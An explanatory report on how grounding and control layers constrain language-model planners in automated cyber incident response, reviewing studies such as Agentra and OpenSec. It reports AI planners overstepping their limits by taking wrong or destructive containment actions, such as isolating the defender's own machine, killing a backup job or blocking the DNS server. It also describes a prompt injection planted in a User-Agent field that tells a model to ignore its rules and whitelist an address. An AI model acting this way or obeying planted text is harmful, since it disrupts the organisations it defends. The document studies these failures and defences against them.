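# How grounding and control layers constrain language-model planners in automated security response

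## Automated security response and the planner's place in it

Automated security response uses software to act against a cyberattack in progress, for example by cutting an infected computer off from the network, disabling a stolen account or blocking an internet address. Until recently, such software mostly carried out instructions people had written in advance. Some newer systems hand the decision to a large language model, called a planner, which reads the evidence of an incident and proposes a response. Because a planner can act on a fact it made up, or propose something more damaging than the attack, designers add other components to constrain it. A grounding layer ties the planner's proposals to outside facts, such as what a detector recorded or which machine the company's inventory lists at an address. A control layer allows, blocks, changes or escalates a proposed action before it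 runs.

A grounding or control layer that blocked every action would prevent all the harmful ones but leave every attack unanswered. Evaluating a layer therefore requires measuring both how many harmful or excessive actions it stops and how many real threats go without a response because of it.

### From alert to action

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets, down to a single login attempt. An incident is an occurrence that puts information or systems in real or imminent danger without lawful authority, or that breaks security law or policy. Events vastly outnumber incidents, so software does the first sorting. Intrusion detection systems monitor network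 traffic, and endpoint detection and response (EDR) products monitor individual computers. Both raise alerts when activity matches a known attack or departs from the usual pattern.

The alerts go to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems. Its analysts work out whether an incident has happened, how far it reaches and how urgent it is. If the incident is real, three jobs follow. Containment stops the attack from spreading, for instance by isolating a computer. Eradication removes the attacker's means of staying or coming back, by deleting the malware and fixing the vulnerability it came through. Recovery restores normal service, often from clean backups. Disabling a breached account can be part of containment or eradication, depending on when it happens.

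Speed matters most at containment. *Agentra* (Patel, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the security vendor CrowdStrike for "breakout time", the interval between an intruder's first foothold and the move to other machines. CrowdStrike's average for criminal intrusions in 2025 was 29 minutes, and its fastest case was 27 seconds. Vendors have an interest in alarming numbers, but even the average leaves little time for an alert to sit in a queue, and nobody reading logs by hand could respond within 27 seconds.

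Automatic containment is older than language models and fairly uncontroversial when its use is limited. Nelson and colleagues suggest configuring ordinary security products to automatically quarantine malware or move a compromised computer to an isolated network. They also recommend that staff remain able to choose containment actions manually.

### Playbooks, and what a planner adds

The usual tool for automating a response with more than one step is the playbook, a prewritten sequence of actions for a known kind of incident. OASIS's *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0* defines CACAO, a machine-readable format that organisations can use to write and share playbooks. In this scheme, a mitigation playbook might temporarily quarantine an affected device, and a remediation playbook would later clean it and lift the quarantine.

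Two public catalogues from the American research organisation MITRE supply much of the vocabulary. ATT&CK lists attack techniques, based on observations of real attacks (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018, *MITRE ATT&CK*). D3FEND lists countermeasures and links them to the attack techniques they address (MITRE, *About the D3FEND Knowledge Graph Project*). A simple responder that uses these catalogues needs no intelligence, because a detector labels an event with an ATT&CK technique and the software fetches the playbook filed under that label.

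This arrangement lets an engineer read beforehand everything the system will do, but it has well-known limits. OASIS warns that most shared playbooks need some modification before they work in another organisation. Addington's *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* calls playbook systems brittle because they fail when an attack unfolds in a way their writers did not foresee. The lookup also depends on a correct label. One harmless record in Patel and colleagues' test set shows a machine with only one failed name lookup per minute. The researchers later reused the record with a false malicious label, and software that reads only the label cannot detect the mismatch.

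A planner can read the content of an alert, combine it with logs, asset records and threat intelligence, and write a plan for a case that has no playbook. In another event from the same set, an intruder lists the organisation's domain administrators in bulk, a technique for which the static catalogue had no entry. After two rounds of review by a second model, Patel and colleagues' full system produced a three-step plan: watch the accounts more closely, compare the authentication logs with the listing activity, and monitor computers for unusual directory queries. All three steps matched the countermeasures the researchers had listed for that technique. The plan was also proportionate, since an intruder who is only gathering information does not yet call for shutting anything down.

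The price is predictability. Nobody can read through a language model's future plans in advance, and this is why the layers exist.

### One alert, followed through

Suppose EDR software reports a workstation making short, regular connections to an outside server that a threat feed lists as suspicious. Security staff call this pattern beaconing, and it may mean that malware on the machine is contacting the server for instructions. That would fall under what MITRE calls command and control, the techniques attackers use to communicate with systems they control inside a victim's network. Attackers try to make such traffic look ordinary, and MITRE's *Application Layer Protocol* (2017) lists the protocols for web browsing, email and file transfer among those they use to do this. An update program also makes short, regular connections, so at this stage the alert is only a suspicion.

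The first task is to collect evidence. In the system of Patel and colleagues, software turns the alert into a structured record with a timeline, a severity, a suspected root cause and an ATT&CK technique. A separate component then fetches internal material, such as logs and configurations, and external material, such as published reports on the server. This is the main grounding layer, and it runs before the planner. This layer also needs a filter, because an attacker may have written some of the retrieved material. Addington's design, Agent-Lock, strips instruction-like text from untrusted log fields and tags each field with its provenance, meaning its source and how far to trust it.

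Next, the planner drafts a plan by filling in a form, because Agent-Lock does not accept free text at this point. Addington prints an example for this kind of case, in which the action is to isolate a host, the justification is beaconing to a command server, and the risk level is high. A precondition records that an EDR product verified the traffic, with a confidence of 0.95 and the number of the supporting log entry. The last field gives the steps for reversing the isolation. The form matters because ordinary software can look up a log number or a machine's address but can do little with a persuasive paragraph.

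Patel and colleagues then send the plan to a second model, which approves it or returns it with reasons, for a limited number of rounds. At the same stage, *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) instead has the planner generate several candidate actions and predict how long recovery would take after each. If the predictions differ too much, the system abstains, withholding the action and seeking more information, for example by trying the action on a virtual copy of the network.

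Control layers guard the last stretch before execution. For the workstation they would ask roughly these questions:

- Is "isolate a host" on the list of permitted actions?
- Is the target a Tier-0 asset, a system on which the whole organisation depends, such as the domain controller that handles everyone's logins?
- How large is the blast radius, meaning the systems and users that the action would affect?
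- Has anything changed since the planner looked, so that the plan rests on an old picture?
- Does the action need a person's approval?

If the answers are satisfactory, the system sends the command to the EDR product, which disconnects the workstation from the network, and a log records the evidence and the decision.

The two designs order these last steps differently. In the scheme of Patel and colleagues, an analyst approves the whole plan first, and the software then checks each action against the permitted list and a risk score, so these checks can still stop a plan the analyst approved. Agent-Lock runs its rules first and pages a person only when they return "escalate" rather than allowing or blocking the action. This saves analysts' time but makes it more important that the rules are complete.

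### Four ways for a planner to go wrong

People usually use "hallucination" to mean an invented fact. Addington imagines a planner that mistakes the address of a legitimate Microsoft update server for a malicious one and blocks it at the firewall, so no computer in the company receives patches. Hammar and colleagues describe a less harmful case, in which a planner tries to patch a vulnerability that does not exist, which wastes recovery time but breaks nothing.

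In a wrong-target error, the attack is real but the planner acts on something else. Hammar and colleagues mention shutting down a component unrelated to the incident. In the workstation case, the log might also show the company's web proxy, the machine that relays everyone's browsing. If the planner chose the proxy's address instead of the workstation's, it would cut off the whole office and leave the infected workstation running.

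An action that is too broad affects the right target but also much around it, such as isolating the entire office network because of one workstation. Patel and colleagues list isolating a whole cluster of machines among the risky actions that their planners dropped once given threat intelligence.

The remaining error begins with the attacker, who plants text in data that a language model reads so that the model takes it as an instruction. This is called prompt injection. Web requests carry a User-Agent field in which a browser identifies itself, but the sender can put any text there. Addington gives the example of a request whose User-Agent field contains an instruction to ignore the model's rules and whitelist the sender's address. A planner may follow that instruction, whereas a human analyst would dismiss it and possibly keep it as evidence.

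Hammar and colleagues group these errors together, calling an action hallucinated if it fails to reduce the expected time remaining until the task is complete, whatever the cause. That definition is sensible for measuring recovery but too coarse for deciding which layer to build, because different errors need different remedies. Looking up the cited log entry exposes an invented connection, but it doesn't stop the planner from ordering the whole office isolated because of a real one.

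### Right diagnosis, wrong action

Invented facts and planted instructions lead a planner to a wrong diagnosis, but a planner can also choose the wrong target or act too broadly after a correct one. In Addington's clearest example, a planner correctly identifies a DNS tunnel and blocks the DNS server. In a DNS tunnel, an attacker smuggles data out of a network by disguising it as requests to the domain name system, which turns names into numerical addresses. Blocking the server stops the tunnel, but it also stops nearly everything else on the network, because the other computers can no longer find anything by name.

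A diagnosis is a claim about the attacker, but the right response also depends on facts about the defender. If the beaconing malware is on a domain controller instead of a workstation, the evidence and diagnosis are the same and "isolate the host" is still the textbook step, but isolation may stop the whole organisation from logging in. That difference is recorded in the inventory and can't be seen in the network traffic. Nelson and colleagues accordingly list asset criticality and recoverability among the factors for prioritising incidents, along with the stage of the attack and the character of the attacker.

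Timing is another such fact. In one of Addington's scenarios, a planner detects high processor use on a server and kills a backup job, which loses data, without checking the change records that would have shown scheduled maintenance. The processor reading was accurate. Better detection would not have helped in any of these cases, nor would checking only whether the planner's statements about the attack were true.

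### Counting responses

Detecting a threat and deciding whether to respond to it are separate steps and need separate scores. For example, a detector may correctly flag a network scan when the right decision is to keep watching. Response recall is the share of malicious events that receive a relevant response, and the false response rate is the share of harmless events that receive a response.

Patel and colleagues tested static CACAO playbooks, with no language model, on 120 events. The results give a worked example:

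| | Response | No response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious events | 32 | 26 | 58 |
| Harmless events | 15 | 47 | 62 |

Response recall is 32/58, or 0.55. The false response rate is 15/62, or 0.24. Precision, the share of responses that answered a malicious event, is 32/47, or 0.68. F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), is 0.61.

The 26 misses occurred because the lookup had no relevant playbook for nearly half of the malicious events. Detection was not the cause, since every malicious event came with an attack label. Patel and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0.50, but only for harmless events that they had falsely labelled malicious. Their counts across all configurations fit a group of 30 such events. If that is the group's size, all 15 false responses followed a wrong label, and the playbooks triggered no response to correctly labelled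 harmless events.

Precision and F1 also depend on the mix of events. Almost half the events in this test set were malicious, a far higher share than a SOC handles on an ordinary day. With the same recall and false response rate, 1,000 events of which 10 were malicious would produce about 6 correct responses and 240 needless ones, a precision of roughly 2 per cent. The real figure would differ, since the researchers deliberately planted the false labels, but F1 scores from balanced test sets deserve some caution. F1 also weights missed threats and needless responses equally, which few organisations would do.

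These measures also don't show how drastic a response was. Patel and colleagues count a response as relevant if it cites at least one countermeasure on their reference list for the event, so a plan that isolated the workstation and then the rest of the building could count as a success. Overreaction therefore has to be counted separately. When Patel and colleagues did this, they found that the static playbooks recommended no harmful actions, but every planner they added without further checks recommended some.

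## How planners behave when nothing checks their actions

Patel and colleagues judged planners by their written plans. Barnes (2026), in *OpenSec*, let language models act through working controls and counted their actions. No grounding layer checked the models' facts, and no control layer checked their commands before they took effect. The results therefore show roughly how planners behave before a designer adds either layer.

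### A simulated attack with working controls

Each OpenSec run, or episode, simulates one attack and lasts up to 15 steps. The attacker sends a phishing email, uses the stolen login, moves to another computer, reaches valuable data and tries to send it out. A second language model chooses the attacker's moves, but only from those the simulator allows at that stage.

The planner can search logs and open emails or alerts. It can also isolate a computer, block an internet domain or reset a user's account, and it finishes by submitting a report. The attack advances while the planner reads, so gathering more evidence gives the attacker time. Each piece of evidence is labeled untrusted, corroborated or verified, and every scenario includes prompt injections.

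Barnes scores only executed containment commands, using fixed rules to compare each target with the scenario's answer key. A planner gets no credit for recommending in its report that a computer be isolated if it never issues the command. The wrong-containment rate, which Barnes calls the false positive rate, is the share of episodes in which at least one containment action hit a wrong target.

Another measure, the evidence-gated action rate, is the share of containment actions that the planner took only after fetching trusted evidence about the action's target. Isolating a computer without first opening a log that mentions it counts against the planner even if the computer is infected, because a planner that guesses correctly may be wrong the next time.

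The January 2026 paper covers 40 episodes for each of four models. An accompanying post, *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026), repeats those results and adds four more models, with figures up to 19 February. The first four rows of the table are the models in the paper. The fourth column is the third divided by the second.

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Wrong-containment rate | Wrong containment, as a share of episodes with any | Average step of first containment | Actions preceded by trusted evidence |
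|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 4.1 | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 10.6 | 39.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 8.6 | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 9.0 | 54.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 9.8 | 72.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 7.8 | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 97.5% | 60% | 62% | 4.3 | 35.2% |
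| Kimi K2.5 | 52.5% | 45% | 86% | 10.6 | 26.7% |

GPT-5.2 acted in every episode and hit a wrong target in 33 of the 40. Sonnet 4.5 usually investigated for much longer. In one recorded episode it read evidence until step 11, isolated the right computer at step 12, blocked a harmless domain at step 13, and then filed its report.

Barnes concludes that the models correctly identified the real threat whenever they acted, but lacked restraint. If a planner's diagnosis is reliable, the control layer mainly has to remove unnecessary actions, but if the planner also misjudges what is malicious, the system needs better evidence as well.

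### Restraint or misdiagnosis?

The first half of that conclusion is hard to verify, because the paper doesn't report how often each of the four models contained a correct target. It gives the ratio of wrong to correct containment actions per episode, which was between 0.42 and 0.44 for all four. (Barnes calls this ratio "blast radius", though the term usually means something else.) So the models clearly contained many correct targets, but an average can't show that they did so every time they acted.

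The same ratio, 0.43, means that about three in ten containment actions were wrong. GPT-5.2's 82.5% is much higher because it counts every episode with at least one wrong action, however many correct actions the episode also contains. The post's remark that an agent at this level creates more incidents than it resolves is hard to reconcile with a planner whose correct actions outnumbered its wrong ones by more than two to one. One wrong action can still do serious damage, and neither figure measures how serious.

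A planner might block a harmless billing site because it believes the site is malicious, or because it is mildly suspicious and acts anyway. Only the second is a failure of restraint, but the scores don't separate the two. Asking the planner to classify every computer and domain before it acts would help to tell them apart.

*frontier security agents lack restraint* reports transcripts in which GPT-5.2 repeatedly blocked domains with names suggesting billing or human resources, and all eight models opened with nearly the same sequence of lookups whatever the scenario contained. From these transcripts, Barnes infers that the models were following habits learned in training, and suggests that later training for helpfulness gave them no reason to hold back. This is plausible, but no experiment tested it by varying the training. Barnes also tentatively suggests that Sonnet 4.5's caution may come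 from Anthropic's published principles for its models, but the results for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, from the same company, count against this explanation.

GPT-5.2 also repeatedly isolated the computer that the attacker moves to midway through the attack. The answer key marks this as wrong, although many responders would defend it. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that isolated a finance workstation before an intruder reached it, and counts the result as a success because the intruder got none of the files. Its scoring deducts at most 20% for disrupting machines where the attacker is not present. Some of what looks like overreaction in OpenSec may therefore be a disagreement about how early a defender should act, although blocking the billing and HR domains is harder to excuse.

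The evidence-gated action rate gives mixed support to the case for restraint. Most actions by the four original models came without trusted evidence about the target. But Sonnet 4.6, one of the added models, had the highest rate, 72.2%, and still hit a wrong target in 37 of 40 episodes. The rate counts whether a planner opened a relevant log, not whether the log supported the action. A grounding layer that only requires the planner to cite an entry could have the same weakness.

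### What the episodes leave out

Every OpenSec episode contains a real attack, although the post's opening criticizes models for acting in "episodes they should have left alone". The test measures actions against wrong targets during real incidents, so it can't provide a false response rate. This is a large omission for a SOC, where most alerts are harmless.

Barnes also describes the scenarios inconsistently, listing 60 evaluation scenarios, 20 of them at the "standard" difficulty, but then reporting the use of 40 standard ones. The percentages fit 40 runs (82.5% of 20 would be 16.5 episodes), so perhaps each scenario ran twice, or the list is wrong. If each ran twice, the results contain less independent evidence than 40 different scenarios would provide. Even if all 40 runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the wrong-containment rate would be roughly 31% to 60% for Sonnet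 4.5 and 68% to 91% for GPT-5.2. The gap between those two models is probably real, but the ranking of the models in between is much less certain.

The settings may have mattered too. According to *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), the project's public leaderboard, Barnes limited each reply to 600 tokens (word fragments) and did not turn on extended reasoning. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 used no reasoning tokens. This is a fair test of how the models, which are no longer current, behave by default, but not of the best a careful designer could get from them.

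### The cost of holding back

Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest wrong-containment rate of the four original models, partly because it took no containment action in 15 of its 40 episodes. *Frontier security agents lack restraint* reports that the attacker reached the data-theft stage every time, so the model's response recall was at most 62.5%.

Sonnet 4.5 hit a wrong target in 72% of the episodes in which it acted, compared with 70% for DeepSeek and 82.5% for GPT-5.2. With so few episodes, these differences could be chance. Sonnet 4.5's caution clearly affected whether it acted, but its effect on how well the model chose targets was much less clear. A control layer that only made a planner less likely to act might produce the same pattern, with fewer wrong containments and more attacks left running.

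OpenSec's reward gives little protection against either mistake. A correct containment action earns 1 point and a wrong one costs 0.5, while each step costs 0.1. Missing the attack costs nothing. A planner that believes a target is correct with probability *p* can therefore expect to gain

*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) − 0.1

from spending a step on containment, which is positive whenever *p* is above 0.4. Acting pays even when the planner thinks it is more likely to be wrong than right. The leaderboard also states that the penalty stops at 1 point for each type of action, so after two wrong isolations a third adds no further penalty.

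Barnes deliberately left out a penalty for missed attacks to study overreaction first, and acknowledges that a model could score well by trying everything. Of the four models, DeepSeek had the highest average reward (3.45) and Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest (2.37), even though Sonnet 4.5 had the fewest wrong-containment episodes.

### An attempt to train restraint

Barnes also used the reward to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and adjusts towards those that score well. The training method, GDPO, puts the parts of the reward on a common scale before adding them, so that no single part dominates.

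The trained model contained something in 75% of episodes and submitted a report in only 25%. Its wrong-containment rate was 70%, and its correct-containment figure was 47.5%. If the correct-containment figure is also a share of episodes, the model contained only wrong targets in more than a quarter of them.

Barnes compares these numbers with those of Sonnet 4.5 and finds no clear improvement in calibration, meaning the match between how readily a model acts and how often it is right. The comparison can't show the effect of training, because Sonnet is a different and far more capable model and the paper gives no results for Qwen3-4B before training. Barnes still argues that the model learned to act more often and accept the limited penalties. This is plausible given how the reward is calculated, but it is unproven without a baseline. As remedies, Barnes proposes training first on examples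 of good responses, adding a penalty for missed attacks later, and rewarding the planner for checking evidence before it acts.

### Other tests, and errors in the other direction

Boboila and colleagues found far worse behaviour when they connected a planner directly to raw security logs. On a test network, they ran a real attack in which an intruder obtains a fraudulent certificate and uses it to become an administrator. They recorded the planner's commands without executing them. GPT-4o-mini, a small and older model, issued 469 commands, of which 18 were correct. It tried to isolate the defender's own machine 313 times, and five commands would have deleted an account that the certificate authority needs.

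A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did no better. It ordered an isolation in every call in a sample of 20, and none was correct. Eleven targeted an important engineering workstation, and nine targeted the machine running the defender's endpoint security.

The researchers then put a grounding layer in front of GPT-4o-mini. This software grouped the events by the account responsible and gave the planner specific targets, such as a certificate's serial number. The same model now issued four commands in seven minutes, all correct. This suggests that much apparent recklessness comes from asking a planner to find one intruder among many ambiguous events. However, the test favored the grounding layer, because the software included detectors for fraudulent certificates and newly created administrator accounts, each paired with a matching remedy. The four correct commands were two certificate revocations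 and two account deletions, so the detectors had largely determined what the planner should do.

In other tests, language models did too little. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models the disk contents of hacked servers and asked for an investigation and a repair plan. The models included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both newer than those in OpenSec. Every model scored higher on detection than on planning, and for GPT-5.5 the gap was 34.7 percentage points. The models tended to propose the obvious first fix and leave the rest of the repair unfinished. Because other language models graded these written plans, the test doesn't show what the planners would have done with live controls, but it supports the existence of a gap between diagnosis and action that is separate from overreaction.

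In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested models whose job was to close false alarms in a simulated company. The models removed 90% of the false alarms they saw, but also dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks. The direction of a model's mistakes may depend partly on the task and the controls it receives, but the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

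A correct diagnosis can also fail to change what the system does. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a single case from a simulated security team, in which one agent correctly traced malicious traffic to a network gateway and objected that the lead agent had contained a different one. The lead refused to change the target, and the final record still listed the wrong gateway.

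OpenSec has no human baseline, so it can't show how many wrong containments a competent analyst would make under the same pressure. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial comparison. Five people with experience of log analysis defended a network of 37 virtual machines for two hours, while simulated employees generated ordinary activity. They could shut machines down or disconnect them from the network. The people handled false alarms better than every automated defender and had the lowest combined loss from the attack and the disruption. One automated defender followed handwritten rules and acted on every alert, which blocked the attacker effectively but caused a large loss of service. None of the automated defenders used language models, so the result is not direct evidence about planners.

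## Grounding plans in retrieved facts and reviewing them with a second model

Designers can constrain a planner by giving it better facts or by having its plan reviewed before anyone acts on it. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study of SOC practitioners, most participants thought extra context was an effective way to reduce hallucinations, and some imagined a second model verifying the first. One described a similar check by humans, the "four-eyes principle", which requires at least two people to approve a playbook before its release.

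Agentra, whose test set supplied the earlier example of counting responses, uses both methods. Patel and colleagues added its components one at a time and scored the plans after each addition. Their main result is that harmful recommendations appeared when they added the planner and disappeared once it had retrieved facts. Their data are stronger evidence that the planner introduced the harmful recommendations than that retrieval eliminated them.

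### From alert to approved plan

For the beaconing workstation, Agentra's software would first turn the EDR alert into the structured record described earlier. The record also holds indicators of compromise (traces such as a suspicious address or a file's fingerprint), a snapshot of the machine's state and a list of candidate countermeasures from D3FEND. If the detector didn't supply a technique or countermeasures, the software looks for them in public catalogues and in services such as VirusTotal, which collects reports on suspicious files and addresses. The planner reads only this record, not the raw logs, which keeps out a lot of noise but also means that any mistake in the record is passed on to the planner.

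The software then takes search terms from the record and retrieves related material for the planner, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The planner can't run searches itself. A separate agent, the Moderator, searches the organisation's records and outside threat intelligence, and checks the results before the planner receives them. It looks for hidden instructions, sources outside an approved list, countermeasures that don't exist in D3FEND, and claims that contradict the organisation's data. It rejects suspect material or rewrites it with a note of its source. Patel and colleagues did not test how well this screening withstands a determined attacker.

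Next, the planner compares the incident with the existing playbooks and keeps one, extends one or writes a new one. It produces a list of steps, each citing a D3FEND countermeasure, but cannot carry them out.

A validator is another language model that receives the plan, the planner's reasoning, the incident record, the screened material, the organisation's compliance policies and the list of permitted actions. It votes yes or no on the plan and gives a reason. In the general design, *n* validators vote and a plan needs at least *k* approvals. With fewer approvals, the planner revises the plan using the validators' reasons, up to a fixed number of rounds. If no version passes, the software sends the case and the validators' comments to the SOC. A plan that passes goes to an analyst, and then to the checks that precede execution.

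The validator works from the same record and retrieved material as the planner. It can therefore detect a plan that doesn't follow from the evidence, such as one that isolates the web proxy when the record names the workstation. It is much less able to detect errors in the record itself.

### What each kind of fact can check

Threat intelligence is information about attackers and their tools, gathered from incidents elsewhere. For the workstation, it could show whether other defenders have reported the outside server and what malware that uses the server usually does next. It also fills gaps in what a model learned in training. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) points out that a model trained on past incidents can't generate responses to vulnerabilities discovered since. However, threat intelligence doesn't show who in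 the company depends on the workstation.

A closed list of countermeasures allows a simpler check. Agentra's evaluation used 44 D3FEND identifiers, so software can look up whether a cited identifier is on the list and whether it suits the attack technique. In an example from *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), a model labelled an observed behaviour T1556.004 and described that technique as bypassing User Account Control, a Windows safeguard. T1556.004 is a real ATT&CK number, but it refers to tampering with logins on network devices. A lookup catches this sort of error by comparing the number with the name.

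In the same test, a model reported a commit ID, which identifies a version of a program's source code, as the fingerprint of a malicious file. A lookup might miss this error, and a format check could too, because both are long strings of letters and digits. Software or a person has to check the source document to catch it. Checking a plan against a list of approved countermeasures also can't determine whether the plan applies them to the right machine.

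That requires knowledge of the organisation. Agentra stores logs, machines, past incidents and policies as a graph whose links record how they relate. Retrieval can follow the links from an address to the machine that uses it, and then to the services that need that machine. This could distinguish the workstation from the proxy, or reveal that the "workstation" is a domain controller.

*Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Koh and colleagues, 2026) uses a malware case to show why it matters to connect evidence from different logs. Intrusion alerts showed malicious traffic from an internal address but did not name a user. Login records linked that address to an account and a computer name but showed no sign of an attack. Web logs showed the same address downloading a script, which could have been harmless. By matching the address across all three, the model identified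 the person, the machine and the malicious download. With only the intrusion alerts, a planner could have detected a problem but not determined which account to disable.

### Adding the layers one at a time

The 120 test events came from three public security datasets. Of these, 58 were malicious and 62 were harmless, though 30 of the harmless events were apparently mislabeled as malicious. Patel and colleagues rewrote the outside attack scenarios as log entries from Kubernetes, software that runs applications across a cluster of machines.

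The event summaries may have made the task easier than responding to a real alert. One names Mimikatz, a well-known password-stealing tool, and another begins by describing an account as compromised. If the planners read these summaries, as the set-up suggests, they were given the hardest part of the diagnosis.

The researchers tested five pairs of models, labelled M1 to M5, once each with a single random seed:

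| Pair | Planner | Validator | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Qwen3-32B | Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | Blank page |
| M2 | Qwen3-32B | Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | Existing playbook |
| M3 | Qwen3-32B | Foundation-Sec-8B | Existing playbook |
| M4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Foundation-Sec-8B | Existing playbook |
| M5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Existing playbook |

M4 shows the largest change that ends in full coverage of the attacks. Each row below adds one step to the row above it. The fourth column gives the average share of a plan's cited countermeasures that appear on the researchers' reference list for the event.

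| M4 configuration | Malicious events answered, of 58 | Mislabelled harmless events answered | Cited countermeasures on the reference list | Projected harmful-action rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static playbooks | 32 | 50% | 0.85 | 0.0% |
| Planner added | 52 | 97% | 0.15 | 16.0% |
| Validator added | 52 | 83% | 0.15 | 17.5% |
| Screened threat intelligence added | 56 | 93% | 0.68 | 0.9% |
| Asset graph added | 58 | 90% | 0.68 | 0.0% |

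The planner responded to 20 attacks that the playbooks had missed, but about one in six of its plans was harmful. Adding the validator raised that share slightly, though the increase could easily be chance. The validator, Foundation-Sec-8B, is a small model for reviewing plans from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The share of harmful plans fell sharply when threat intelligence was added.

The asset graph gets credit for reducing one pair's rate of harmful plans from 0.9% to 0%. That 0.9% was a single plan, since two harmful plans in a test of 120 events would be at least 1.7%. The other four pairs had already reached 0% without the graph. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence that knowledge of the organisation's assets prevented harmful plans, although it ought to prevent some of the worst mistakes.

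M1 had the best F1, at 0.84, against 0.81 for M4. With every layer in place, M1 responded to 52 attacks and 14 harmless events, while M4 responded to all 58 attacks and 27 harmless events. Choosing M1 over M4 would therefore mean missing six attacks to avoid 13 needless responses. F1 is not enough to judge whether that trade is worthwhile, because it doesn't account for how much harm each mistake does.

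The validator in M5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the opposite problem from M4's. It rejected most of GPT-5's proposals, and many events timed out before the two models agreed. Response recall fell from 0.91 to 0.14, or from 53 attacks answered to 8. The pair also answered only one harmless event, so the false response rate alone would have made the validator look successful.

Among the plans that passed M5's validator, the harmful-action rate rose from 14.2% to 33.3%, although this is based on very few plans. Adding only a validator raised the rate in four of the five pairs but lowered it in M2, from 10.4% to 2.2%. Patel and colleagues suggest that without a fixed vocabulary, the models could not reliably separate useful corrections from spurious citations. M5 partly recovered with the threat intelligence step, which brought its recall to 0.62 and its harmful-action rate to zero. With every layer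 in place, its recall was 0.57.

### What the harmful-action rate leaves out

Patel and colleagues count a plan as harmful if it recommends an irreversible action for an event at the reconnaissance or discovery stage, when the intruder is still gathering information. Wiping a server because someone listed its user accounts would count. This definition covers a real but narrow kind of excessive response.

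Isolating a whole office because one workstation is beaconing would not count as a harmful action, because beaconing belongs to a later stage of an attack and an administrator can reverse the isolation. Blocking the DNS server to stop a DNS tunnel would be excluded for the same reasons, so a planner could make both mistakes repeatedly and still have a harmful-action rate of zero.

The definition is also why M4 could produce no harmful plans while responding to 27 of the 30 harmless events that were mislabelled. A needless response counts as harmful only if it is irreversible and the event belongs to one of the two early stages. Under this definition, locking an employee out of an account because of a false report of password theft would be a false response but not a harmful one.

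The count of false responses may be too low. The researchers used attack techniques to build the reference lists that decide whether a response counts. Harmless events with no attack label have no technique, so it appears that no plan for them could count as a response, whatever it recommended. The results are consistent with this. In every configuration, including the planner that answered 97% of the mislabelled events, the mislabelled events account for all the false responses, leaving none from the 32 with no attack label.

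M4's rate of 0.9% also suggests that it produced plans for some harmless events that were not labelled as attacks. One harmful plan gives a rate of 0.9% only if there were between 106 and 117 plans in all. Only 88 events were labelled as attacks, rightly or wrongly, so at least 18 plans must have been for harmless events without that label. This assumes that the rate is a share of plans, which is the natural reading of the definition. The extra plans may have recommended only monitoring, but a SOC that adopted M4 because of its reported figures might get considerably more plans than it expected.

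### Did the retrieved facts make the difference?

The step that cut the harmful-action rate introduced threat intelligence material, the Moderator's screening of that material, and a check on the range of D3FEND countermeasures each plan cited, all at once. Patel and colleagues credit the intelligence with helping planners drop risky actions, and the screening and the check with narrowing the citations. No configuration had one without the others, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The difference matters in practice because checking citations against a list is predictable and takes few resources, while gathering and screening outside documents is less predictable and takes more. Running the list check alone would have shown how much the documents added.

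The improvement in citations is even harder to interpret, because the plans were constrained and scored with the same closed vocabulary, and grounding and scoring used the same stored copies of the D3FEND material. Some of the rise from 0.15 to 0.68 therefore comes from planners adopting the scorer's terms. A valid countermeasure outside the 44 in that vocabulary would have lowered a plan's score.

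The results for the other four pairs (M1, M2, M3 and M5) are also odd. Patel and colleagues measured the share of reference countermeasures that each plan cited, and the share of cited countermeasures that were on the reference list. The two shares usually differ, because a plan can be complete but padded, or short but accurate. After the third step, they agreed to within 0.01 in all four pairs. One simple explanation is that most plans either reproduced the reference list or missed it entirely. A model could produce this pattern by copying the D3FEND entry for the technique it had been given, which would be useful but could also be done with a lookup table.

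This problem affects the fall in harmful actions less, and for M4 the fall is too large to dismiss as chance. But the harm is only projected, because no plan ran on a real network and the researchers estimated consequences from a fixed map of service dependencies. Software also stood in for the approving analyst. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that planners wrote fewer irreversible steps for early-stage events once the whole third step was in place.

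Retrieval did not help with false labels. When it was added, the number of mislabelled harmless events that drew a response stayed the same in M2 and M3 and rose in the other three pairs, with the largest increases in M1 (from 6 to 13) and M5 (from 1 to 9). The asset graph changed these counts by only one or two events. Retrieval probably didn't help because its search terms come from the incident record, which already contains the false label. If the label is "credential theft", retrieval returns accurate documents about credential theft, and the planner uses them to write a response to an attack that isn't happening. A check that compared the label with the event itself would have had a better chance of catching the false labels, for instance by testing whether one failed name lookup per minute resembles any attack.

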